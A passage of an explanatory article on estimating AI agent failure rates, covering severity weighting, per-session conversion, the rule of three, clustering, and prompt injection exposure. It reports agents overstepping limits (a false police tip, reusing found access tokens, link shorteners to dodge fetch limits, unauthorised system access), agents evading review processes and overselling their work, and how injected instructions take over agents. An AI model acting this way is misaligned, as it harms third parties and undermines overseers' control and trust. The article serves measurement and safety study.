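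A single severity for all irreversible actions is therefore too crude. If 80 of the 8,000 were large payments with a severity of 10,000, they would make up 42% of the new total. An analyst who misjudged those 80 could get the total badly wrong, even after counting the other 999,920 calls perfectly.

Anthropic's risk scores can't replace the severities. Anthropic intends them for comparing calls with each other, not as absolute measurements, and the highest score is only ten times the lowest. Even if every irreversible call scored 10 and every other call scored 1, the irreversible calls would make up 7.5% of the total score.

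The weighted count also assumes that every class fails equally often. To estimate expected harm, an analyst has to multiply each class by its own failure rate, *p*:

expected harm = Σₖ (nₖ × pₖ × sₖ)

If users had to approve every irreversible action in the example and caught nine in ten of the mistakes, these actions' share of expected harm would fall from 71% to about 20%. They would have to approve only one call in 125, far fewer than if they checked every change. But the software would have to identify those calls before carrying them out.

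### Can harmless-looking steps add up to harm?

Suppose an agent opens a private file of staff salaries, summarises it and posts the summary on a public page. The user allowed it to read the file, and posting updates is part of its job. A filter that checks each call against a list of dangerous tools would let both calls through. Someone can delete the post later, but people may already have read it.

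Stein notes that some actions are harmful only in combination, which is a serious objection to counting only irreversible calls. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample can't show how single actions build into longer sequences.

The objection is weaker against a filter that can see the agent's history. Claude scored each sampled call with the preceding conversation in view, so it could have detected that a post contained salaries from a private file. But nothing in view would have justified a high score for the earlier read of that file, because the post hadn't happened yet.

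The history can also be incomplete. The software may have replaced older messages with a summary, or one subagent may have read the file while another wrote the post. The steps can even be split between unrelated agents. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* describes a UK government test in which an agent publicly posted a summary of its progress, and a separate agent later found the summary and continued the work.

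Reviewing every combination of calls isn't practical. A session with 101 tool calls, the average that Zhu and colleagues found for coding agents, contains 5,050 pairs of calls, and some harms take more than two steps. An easier method, which security engineers call taint tracking, is to mark a session once the agent has read something private and treat any later message to outsiders as a more serious class of call.

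The weighted count can include such a class. Suppose that 2,000 of the reversible actions in the example are posts or messages sent after the agent read private data. Raising their severity from 1 to 100 would add 198,000 to the total, or about 18%. To find these actions, the analyst would need session records, which a sample of unlinked calls can't provide.

Counting each action as a separate failure can also greatly overstate the number of incidents, because a single incident can involve thousands of actions. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites a reconstruction of one intrusion in which an AI agent took roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

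### The false tip to Philadelphia police

The context of a call can matter a lot, as a real case shows. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described unintended actions by Claude models on real websites. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a police form for tips.

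The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form late on July 18.

Anthropic's instructions to the model prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but they did not rule out sending forms in general. A rule about effects, such as never sending anything to a real organisation, would have prohibited the tip even if nobody had thought of police forms in advance.

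Opening the page and typing into the form did no harm. Only the submission could do damage, so the case is a poor example of several harmless steps adding up. But the submission is hard to recognise as dangerous from the call alone, because a click on a "Submit" button could also send a search query. A filter would have needed to see the text and know who would receive it.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The agent could not retract the tip, but this safeguard prevented most of the possible harm. Anthropic did not discover the tip until September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted weeks of work in that time. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Whether someone can reverse an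 action before it does harm therefore depends partly on how soon they notice it.

Other cases in Anthropic's report fit the objection about sequences better. Claude Mythos 5 came across access tokens that still worked in the settings file for a local government's property map, and it used them to query the map's server directly. Reading a settings file and querying a server are both normal steps in understanding how a website works. The problem was that the model used the tokens to get around a restriction.

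In another case, the same model took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database without paying the required fee. If these queries only read data, a count of actions would miss the incident. The same applies to Claude's use of link-shortening services to get around limits on which pages it could fetch.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Its new tools blocked every case described in the report, but that is weak evidence that they will catch new ones.

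### Does Anthropic's report give a denominator?

Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of incidents or the number of transcripts reviewed, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. It also doesn't give the share of test runs in which the behaviour appeared. The report's four categories are types of behaviour, not a count of incidents. Anthropic was still searching a much larger set of transcripts when it published the report, so later reports could contain more cases even if Claude's behaviour had improved.

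An earlier report on more serious incidents does include denominators. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The published figures give very different rates depending on which transcripts an analyst counts.

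| Transcripts counted | Number | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan, of cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Later scan, transcripts flagged for closer review | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Later scan, all transcripts | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The first rate is about 2,600 times the last. The larger total includes many transcripts in which Claude could not reach an outside system, so dividing by it makes the incidents look rarer than they were in tests where they could happen. The first scan comes closer to measuring exposure to this harm, although it missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

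None of these rates is per action, because one transcript can contain hundreds of tool calls. The most useful denominator for the false tip would be the number of forms Claude submitted on real websites during the tests. One false tip would suggest a much more common fault if Claude had submitted 50 forms than if it had submitted 50,000.

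## How does a failure rate per action translate into one per conversation?

If one action in 10,000 fails, about 2% of sessions (the agent equivalent of conversations) with 200 actions contain at least one failure. This conversion assumes that every action has the same failure rate and that actions fail independently of one another. Real failures often cluster, and their rate can change during a session, so the conversion gives only a rough first estimate.

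### From one action to a whole session

Let *p* be the failure rate per action and *n* the number of actions in a session. Each action goes right with probability 1 − *p*. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all *n* actions go right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Every other session contains at least one failure:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.0001 and *n* = 200, this gives 1 − 0.9999^200, or 1.98%.

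For rare failures, multiplying *n* by *p* gives almost the same answer, here 2%. The product is slightly too high because it counts a session with two failures twice. It is about 1% above the true value when *np* is 0.02 and 5% above when *np* is 0.1. For larger values, the product can exceed 100%, so it no longer works as a probability. At one failure in 100 actions, it would give a session of 200 actions a 200% chance of failing.

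| Failure rate per action | 10 actions | 100 actions | 200 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 18% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.10% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.010% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.010% | 0.020% | 0.10% |

Developers more often start from a target per session, *P*, and need the rate per action that would meet it. Solving the formula for *p* gives:

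*p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*) ≈ *P*/*n*

If at most one session in 1,000 may contain a failure and each session has 200 actions, the agent can fail on at most one action in 200,000. If sessions grow to 1,000 actions, the limit is one in a million. An agent that takes on longer jobs therefore must be more reliable per action to keep the same failure rate per session.

### What counts as a failure, and what counts as *n*

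*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same formula for chains of reasoning, assuming the final answer is right only if every step is. Under that assumption, a model that gets 99% of its steps right is more likely than not to fail a 69-step task. But agents can often repair their mistakes. An edit that breaks a test may do no harm if the agent fixes it two calls later, but the agent can't take back an email sent to the wrong customer. For estimating harm, *p* should include only the failures that nobody corrects in time.

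The value of *n* also depends on the type of harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited for a reply until the run ended. It took 98 steps, but only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent, and both were mistakes. For the risk of unwanted changes, *n* is therefore two.

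Some failures can't be attributed to any single action, such as the salary summary posted on a public page. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a similar leak of customer records. An analyst has to count failures like these per session from the start.

### Any failure, or the number of failures?

When failures are rare, the chance of at least one failure in a session nearly equals the expected number of failures, but in long sessions the expected number can be noticeably higher. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 emails per session and one in 1,000 goes to the wrong person. The expected number of misdirected emails is one per session, but about 37% of sessions have none, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. Over 1,000 sessions, the agent would misdirect about 1,000 emails, and about 632 sessions would have at least one.

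The expected number of failures per conversation suits harms that add up, such as misdirected emails or wrong payments, because each one affects another person or costs more money. When a single mistake can do nearly all the harm, the chance of at least one failure is a better measure. For example, once an agent has published a password, publishing it again does little further damage.

The expected number of failures is also easier to calculate. An analyst needs only the total number of actions and the average failure rate, and the result holds even if failures cluster. The chance of at least one failure in a session depends on how the actions are grouped. A million actions at a failure rate of one in 1,000 produce about 1,000 failures, whatever the grouping. Those failures affect about 632 sessions if each session has 1,000 actions, and about 995 if each has ten.

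### Sessions of unequal length

Real sessions vary widely in length, so the average can be misleading. If 99 sessions have two actions each and one has 1,000, the average is about 12 actions per session, although no session has close to 12. The long session accounts for 83% of the 1,198 actions.

If one action in 100 fails, putting the average session length of 12 actions into the formula gives an estimate of 11% for the share of sessions that contain a failure. The correct method is to apply the formula to each session and then average the results. Each short session has a 2% chance of a failure and the long one is almost certain to have one, which gives 3% overall. Using the average length gives too high an answer because it treats the long session's failures as if they were spread across many sessions.

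Converting a rate per session into a rate per action produces the opposite error, an underestimate. With the true rate of 3% per session and the average of 12 actions, the formula gives a failure rate of about one in 400 actions, a quarter of the real rate.

The failure rate per session can also be low overall but high for long sessions. At one failure in 1,000 actions, an average of 0.8% of the 100 sessions would contain a failure, but the chance is 0.2% for a short session and 63% for the long one. If users started giving the agent more long jobs, the overall rate would rise quickly even if the agent didn't change.

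The coding logs from Zhu and colleagues have a similar spread. If one tool call in 10,000 failed, the chance of at least one failure would be 0.25% in a session of median length (25 tool calls) and 13% in a session at the 99th percentile (1,438 calls).

Failures can make a session longer as well as result from its length. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. Some sessions are therefore long because the task went badly, and the agent's failure rate could be much lower on long tasks that go smoothly.

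The failure rate per conversation also depends on how a dataset defines a session. *AgentLogs* counts each run of the agent on a task as a separate session, while other datasets would count the whole task as one session. The dataset has about 46 tool calls per session and 78 per task. At one failure in 10,000 calls, the same agent behavior gives a failure rate of roughly 0.5% per session or 0.8% per task.

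### Sampling by call and by session

A session picked at random from the 100 has a 99% chance of being short, but an action picked at random from the 1,198 has an 83% chance of coming from the long session. The average session length is 12 actions if each session counts equally and 835 if each action does. Sampling sessions shows what a typical session is like, while sampling actions shows where most of the agent's actions occur.

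The difference is also large in real data. In the logs from Zhu and colleagues, the shorter half of sessions contains at most 12% of the tool calls, while the busiest tenth contains at least 30%. A sample of calls would include little from a typical short session, and a small sample of sessions could easily miss the very long ones.

Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible comes from a sample of a million calls, so it doesn't determine what share of sessions include an irreversible call. Suppose the calls came from 10,000 sessions with 100 calls each. The 8,000 irreversible calls could fill 80 sessions, or they could appear once each in 8,000 sessions. The share of sessions with an irreversible call could be anywhere from 0.8% to 80%. If the irreversible calls were scattered at random, it would be about 55%.

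Transluce, an AI research lab, sampled by session. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), it used a language model to check 8,600 coding sessions for two kinds of misbehaviour. It found severe "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens a review process without permission, in 1.9% of the sessions from *SWE-chat*. That dataset has about 111 tool calls per session, so the formula gives a rate of around one severe case per 5,800 tool calls.

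That estimate is rough and probably too low. It uses an average length, and Transluce counted each session at most once, even if the agent evaded review several times. Many sessions had no review process to evade, so they added to the denominator without giving the agent a chance to fail. Almost half of the severe cases came from one user, so it is risky to apply the rate to other users.

The other misbehaviour, "overselling", is when the agent gives the user a misleadingly positive account of its work. It usually happens in a message to the user, so turns are a better unit for it than tool calls. Severe cases appeared in 1.8% of sessions, or around one in 700 turns at about 13 prompts per session. Both this rate and the previous one cover only sessions that developers chose to share. If a developer abandoned an agent's work entirely, the log never reached *SWE-chat*, so the worst sessions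 may be missing.

### What a clean record proves

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate could be. In *N* independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*N*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05

*N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

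For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*N*

Under the rule of three, if *N* trials produce no failures, 3/*N* is a 95% upper bound on the true failure rate, because a higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The rule works well even for small tests. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, reports exact bounds of 13.9% for no failures in 20 trials and 5.4% for none in 54, compared with 15% and 5.6% under the rule.

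The size of the test therefore depends on the bound. The table below uses sessions of 200 actions.

| Bound on failures per session | Clean sessions needed | Actions in those sessions | Equivalent bound per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 million | 1 in 2 million |

Testing actions one at a time doesn't reduce the amount of testing. To show that fewer than one action in 200,000 fails, a developer needs 600,000 actions without a failure, as many as in 3,000 full sessions of 200 actions each. Full sessions are the better test because the bound on the failure rate per session then holds however failures cluster within a session, as long as the sessions are independent of each other.

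One failure during the test raises the bound from 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*, so the developer would need about 4,700 sessions instead of 3,000 to support the same claim. Each separate claim also needs its own trials. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with networks, applies the rule to each experimental condition and estimates that showing that damage occurs in under 1% of runs takes a few hundred runs per condition. Ten conditions would take several thousand runs.

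Medical researchers use the same rule when a suspected side effect does not appear in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, says it also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. For agents, long sessions are an important subgroup. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 sessions without a failure, but only 30 are long. The bound is one in 1,000 for that mix of sessions, but about one in ten for long ones.

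A clean record is stronger evidence when the search for failures was more thorough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the checks on an agent catch only half of its failures, the bound doubles to 6/*N*. A short follow-up can also miss failures. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip to Philadelphia police, so a review in the first two months would have recorded no failure.

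Readers cannot always tell what *N* is from a published result. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how AI developers report results at or near zero. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks with 30 attempts each. A Google report counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used directly as *N* in the rule of three. A reported "0%" with no denominator is even weaker evidence, because four failures in 1,000 also round to 0%.

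In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean record should change someone's mind. If a model gives no harmful reply to 520 test prompts, the number in the widely used AdvBench set, the odds that its failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise about 14-fold. The odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise only 1.3-fold, because a model with either rate would probably pass. A test of that size therefore provides strong evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

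### Why single replies are not enough

A developer might test 3,000 single replies, find no failures and conclude that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 actions. Even if that bound applied to every action, up to 18% of sessions with 200 actions could contain a failure. More seriously, the bound may not apply to later actions. Kaur lists a match between test inputs and real use as a condition for any such claim, and a fresh prompt is a poor match for the input to an agent's 150th action.

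By that point, the model is working from a long history. Zhu and colleagues note that standard coding benchmarks reproduce one request in isolation and so understate how much this history grows. In their logs, 9.7% of sessions grew so long that the software had to summarise older messages. This happened an average of 3.7 times per affected session, mostly in the middle of a turn. A test of single replies never includes such a summary, so it can't detect instructions that get lost in one.

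An agent late in a session also works with the results of its earlier mistakes. In the simulated software company, the agent spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for Alex Turner's reply. Each report was reasonable given what the agent believed, and a test that gave the model accurate information would not have revealed the problem. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude analyse 95 failed runs and found that the original mistake typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. These percentages come only from failed runs, so they don't give a failure rate.

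Testers can reach later steps more easily by starting the agent from a prepared state that matches that point in the task. Developers use this method to test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. In these tests the harm is the agent succeeding, so a clean record means that it never got past any stage. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* how little testers can infer from such a record about a long series of attempts.

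In one example, a task has four stages, and an agent has failed ten attempts at each. An attempt is one try at one stage. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, we can conclude with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that conclusion for only ten attempts.

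Both results also depend on what the researchers call the transport assumption, that the agent is no more likely to pass a stage in real use than it was from the prepared state. The test can't check this. An agent that reaches the third stage on its own may have learned something useful on the way that an agent placed there by a tester would lack.

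## What happens to the count when failures are not independent?

If failures cluster within sessions, a log of a million agent actions may carry only as much information as 91,000 independent ones. Clustering changes how many sessions have failures and how far the actual total can differ from the forecast, but not the expected number of failures. Failure rates can also shift during a session, one flaw can affect every copy of a model, and attackers can look for inputs that make an agent fail.

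### How much is a million actions worth?

Suppose a user asks an agent to archive customers who have been inactive for five years, and the agent misreads this as five months. It then archives 100 customers it should have left alone. The log contains 100 failed actions, but they all come from one mistake.

Statisticians describe this kind of clustering with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the actions in a session fail independently and 1 if they all succeed or all fail together. Score each action as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let σ² be the variance of one score. In a session of *m* actions, the individual scores contribute *m*σ² to the variance of the total. Each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of different actions adds another ρσ²:

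variance of the total = *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Independent actions would give only *m*σ². The factor in brackets is the design effect, the number by which an analyst has to divide the sample size to allow for clustering:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 200 actions per session and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05, or about 11, which reduces a million actions to an effective count of about 91,000. A small correlation has a large effect because a session of 200 actions contains so many pairs. If ρ were 1, the effective count would be 5,000, the number of sessions.

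For rare failures, ρ is roughly the chance that an action fails given that another action in the same session has failed. An analyst can estimate it by checking, for each failed action, what share of the other actions in its session also failed. The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and it means that a session with one failed action has about ten other failures.

Suppose agents take a million actions across 5,000 sessions, and one action in 10,000 fails, producing about 100 failures. If the failures are independent, they affect about 99 sessions, and the total will usually be between 80 and 120. If they come in groups of 11, each within a single session, they affect about nine sessions, and the total could easily be between 35 and 165. Applying the formula for independent actions to these grouped failures would therefore overstate the share of sessions with a failure 11-fold and make the total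 look far more predictable than it is.

Clustering also makes a record without failures weaker evidence of reliability. By the rule of three, a million independent actions without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about one in 333,000. With a design effect of 11, the bound rises to about one in 30,000.

The problem is worse when sessions differ in length, because the long ones contain most of the pairs of actions that share a session. *m* should then be the average session length, weighting each session by its number of actions. For 99 sessions with two actions each and one with 1,000, that average is 835, and the design effect is about 43. The 1,198 actions provide about as much information as 28 independent ones. Using the ordinary average of 12 actions would give a design effect of 1.5.

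Sessions can be correlated too. Almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion that Transluce found came from one user, so an analyst of that data should cluster by user rather than by session.

### Does the failure rate stay constant during a task?

The simplest assumption about long tasks is that the risk of failure never changes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied it to data from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those human minutes, and it therefore has a half-life, *h*, like a radioactive substance:

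chance of completing a task of length *t* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

An agent with a half-life of one day's work completes half of all one-day tasks and a quarter of all two-day tasks, because doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord suggested that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

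If the risk of failure were constant, an agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 80% tasks were only a quarter to a sixth as long, so agents failed more often on short tasks than constant risk would imply.

Ord dropped the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the risk change over time:

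chance of completing a task of length *t* = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

Here *s* sets the time scale. The risk is constant if *k* is 1, falls during the task if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimated *k* was mostly around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people.

The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would reach 99% reliability on tasks of about nine minutes if its risk were constant, but only on tasks of about half a minute if *k* = 0.6. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and, according to Ord, gives task lengths for 99% reliability that are about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that nobody knows these lengths with any confidence.

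A falling average failure rate doesn't show that the risk falls within any single task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry a 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry 2%. The average risk in the first hour is 26%. By the fifth hour, most of the high-risk tasks have already failed, and the average risk among the remaining tasks is about 5%. The average has fallen by about four fifths, although the risk never changed for either kind of task.

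Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's success curves can't separate these explanations, and used repeated runs of the same task instead. If the risk is constant, an agent should be as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a two-hour task once, because both involve two hours of the same risk. If the risk rises during a task, the second hour of the two-hour task is riskier than the first, so two one-hour successes are more likely than one two-hour success.

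METR has released two sets of data on individual runs. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, all five leading models in the older set and three of five in the newer set showed signs of rising risk. But when Zhao used only the newer tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. No model in either set showed a clear fall in the main tests.

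These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If long tasks are harder from the first minute, the same pattern could appear without any change in risk during the task. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test agents on the same task cut to several lengths.

Both the evidence against a constant risk and the case for assuming one are therefore weaker than they looked in early 2026. METR also measures whether an agent completes a task, not whether it does damage, and it measures task length by how many minutes a human would take, not by the number of actions. The risk of a harmful mistake, such as emailing the wrong customer, could follow a different curve.

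Short tests can be very misleading if the failure rate rises during a session. Suppose a developer tests the first 50 actions of many sessions and finds one failure in 20,000 actions. If the rate stayed the same, a session of 200 actions would have a 1% chance of a failure. If the rate doubled after every 50 actions, the chance would be 3.7%. Developers can check whether the rate rises by recording each action's position in its session and computing separate failure rates for early and late actions.

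### Errors that cause more errors, and repairs

One reason the failure rate might rise is that a model's earlier mistakes stay in its history. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model had to look up the number for a given word and add it to a running total. The researchers scored each addition separately, so an early mistake did not automatically make later answers wrong.

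Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in the main experiment had more than a 50% chance of having made at least one mistake. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' past answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models coped better with a long history, but they were still less accurate when it contained errors. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns helped.

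Models that reason before answering did not have this weakness. The reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Agents in 2026 generally use reasoning models, so they probably copy their own errors less than the experiment suggests.

An agent can reason well from a false belief. In one simulated company, an agent waited for a reply from a colleague it had never contacted. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% involved something like one error leading to another. They judged this by hand from other researchers' notes, and because every run had failed, the figures don't show how often this happens in general.

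The effect on the count is easy to calculate if each mistake directly causes an average of *r* further mistakes, with *r* below 1. Those mistakes cause *r*² more, and so on:

mistakes per original mistake = 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

Each original mistake leads to a total of two mistakes, including itself, when *r* is 0.5, and ten when *r* is 0.9. If the agent then learns to catch half of its mistakes before they mislead it, *r* falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the total falls to about 1.8. Self-correction can therefore remove far more mistakes than the agent catches directly.

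Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. METR's researchers read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by a newer model, and found that the newer one was much more likely to adapt after a mistake than to repeat the action that had failed. Mistakes are easier to repair when the feedback is clear, such as when tests fail if the code is wrong. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that agents still struggled where feedback was unclear.

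Repair also changes which failures matter. Suppose a session contains 190 file edits and ten emails, and one in 1,000 of each goes wrong. If the agent repairs nine in ten of its bad edits but can't take back an email, 1,000 such sessions leave 19 bad edits and ten bad emails. Emails are 5% of the actions but about a third of the lasting failures.

### One flaw, thousands of users

Copies of a model often make the same error on the same day because they received similar inputs, whereas for two employees it is often a coincidence. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data on repeated runs by the same model on the same task. In 83% of cases, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

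*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form groups of four, each with an original and three variants. The variants change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

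| Result for the five best of 18 models | Score |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right consistently, across repeats and variants | 85.8% on average |
| Lowest and highest of the consistency scores | 80.5% and 92.4% |

The best of these models, GPT-6.2 Astra, still failed to answer consistently in nearly 8% of the groups. All five could solve every group at least some of the time, which suggests some randomness from one attempt to the next. But the failures were also concentrated in one area, with 73% of the wrong answers involving visual perception. A user whose work depends on reading images would therefore see a failure rate well above the average.

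These scores don't measure failure rates in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. The exam also tests only single answers, without tools. Comparing the scores for one try and many is more informative than either score alone.

For an agent with many users, a shared flaw matters most when a common input sets it off. Suppose an agent's copies together take 100 million actions a day and one in 10,000 fails on average. If the failures are independent, there are about 10,000 a day, and hardly ever fewer than 9,700 or more than 10,300. Now suppose they all come from one flaw, which appears on one day in 100, when a popular website changes its order form. That day has a million failures and the other 99 have none. The long-run average is the same, but support staff who could handle 10,000 wrong orders a day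 could not handle a million.

More data from the same model can't fully solve this. If any two of *N* sessions have a correlation of ρ, the sessions are worth:

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

As *N* grows, the effective number of independent sessions approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of only 0.001 across all of a model's sessions, a billion sessions would be no more useful than 1,000 independent ones for predicting how a different version would behave. The billion sessions still show how the current version handles the inputs it has received, but they are much weaker evidence about its successor, or about the current version after the website changes.

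Shared flaws can also undermine automated checks. Suppose an agent makes one error in 1,000 actions and a second copy of the model reviews its work. If the reviewer missed one error in ten at random, one error would get through per 10,000 actions. If it missed eight in ten because it misread most of the same inputs, one would get through per 1,250 actions. A different model, or a simple rule that does not use AI, could catch errors the second copy misses.

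### When someone wants the agent to fail

Attackers can hide instructions for an agent in text that it will read, such as a web page, an email or a comment in a file. This is called prompt injection. A successful attack might make the agent send private data to a stranger. The chance to attack comes when the agent reads the text, not when it acts, so the right measure of exposure is the number of untrusted inputs read:

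expected takeovers = untrusted inputs read × share that carry an attack × chance that an attack works

An agent that reads 100 web pages and then sends one email takes one action but gives attackers 100 opportunities. Analysts should count each text once, when it enters the agent's history. They should also count outside text that arrives indirectly, such as a customer's message pasted into a company's own records.

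The main difference from ordinary failures is that attackers control both how many texts carry an attack and how often attacks work. Suppose agents read 500 million outside texts in a month, one in 100,000 carries an attack, and 2% of attacks work. The expected number of takeovers is 100. If attackers decide this is worthwhile and plant instructions in one text in 1,000, the expected number rises to 10,000, even though the agents and their users haven't changed. Attackers can also choose pages that many agents visit, and an attack that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on others.

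The measured chance that an attack on an AI model works depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. Anthropic published such measurements for Claude Opus 4.6 in its February 2026 system card, which reports the model's safety tests. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, attackers never succeeded in 200 attempts.

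These attempts were far from independent. At a 17.8% success rate per attempt, eight independent attempts would have had about a 79% chance of at least one success, and 200 would have made success almost certain. Some test cases were probably easy to attack, while others withstood every attempt. Extrapolating from the first attempt's success rate as if attempts were independent would have overstated the risk in this test.

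Later models did much better. The Decoder reported that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The average success rate per attempt against Opus 5 is therefore between about 0.13%, if only one attempt worked in each successful case, and 2.0%, if all 15 did. Attackers also failed in all 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes, but it also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

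In real use, the figure for many attempts is usually more relevant. An attacker can buy access to the same model, try 200 versions of an attack in private, and publish only the one that worked, so the victim's log would show a single attempt.

A clean test is also weaker evidence of safety against attackers than against accidents. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of what agents meet, the rule of three would put the attack success rate below about 2.3%. But attackers look for scenarios that the testers left out rather than choosing at random.

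### Which unit fits which failure?

The same agent can fail in all of these ways, and each kind of failure needs its own unit of exposure. The example below uses invented numbers for a year in which agents send a million customer emails. The last column is the number of units times the chance of a failure times the number of wrong emails that one failure causes.

| What goes wrong | Unit | Units in the year | Chance of failure per unit | Wrong emails per failure | Expected wrong emails |
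|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-off slip, such as a mistyped address | Action | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
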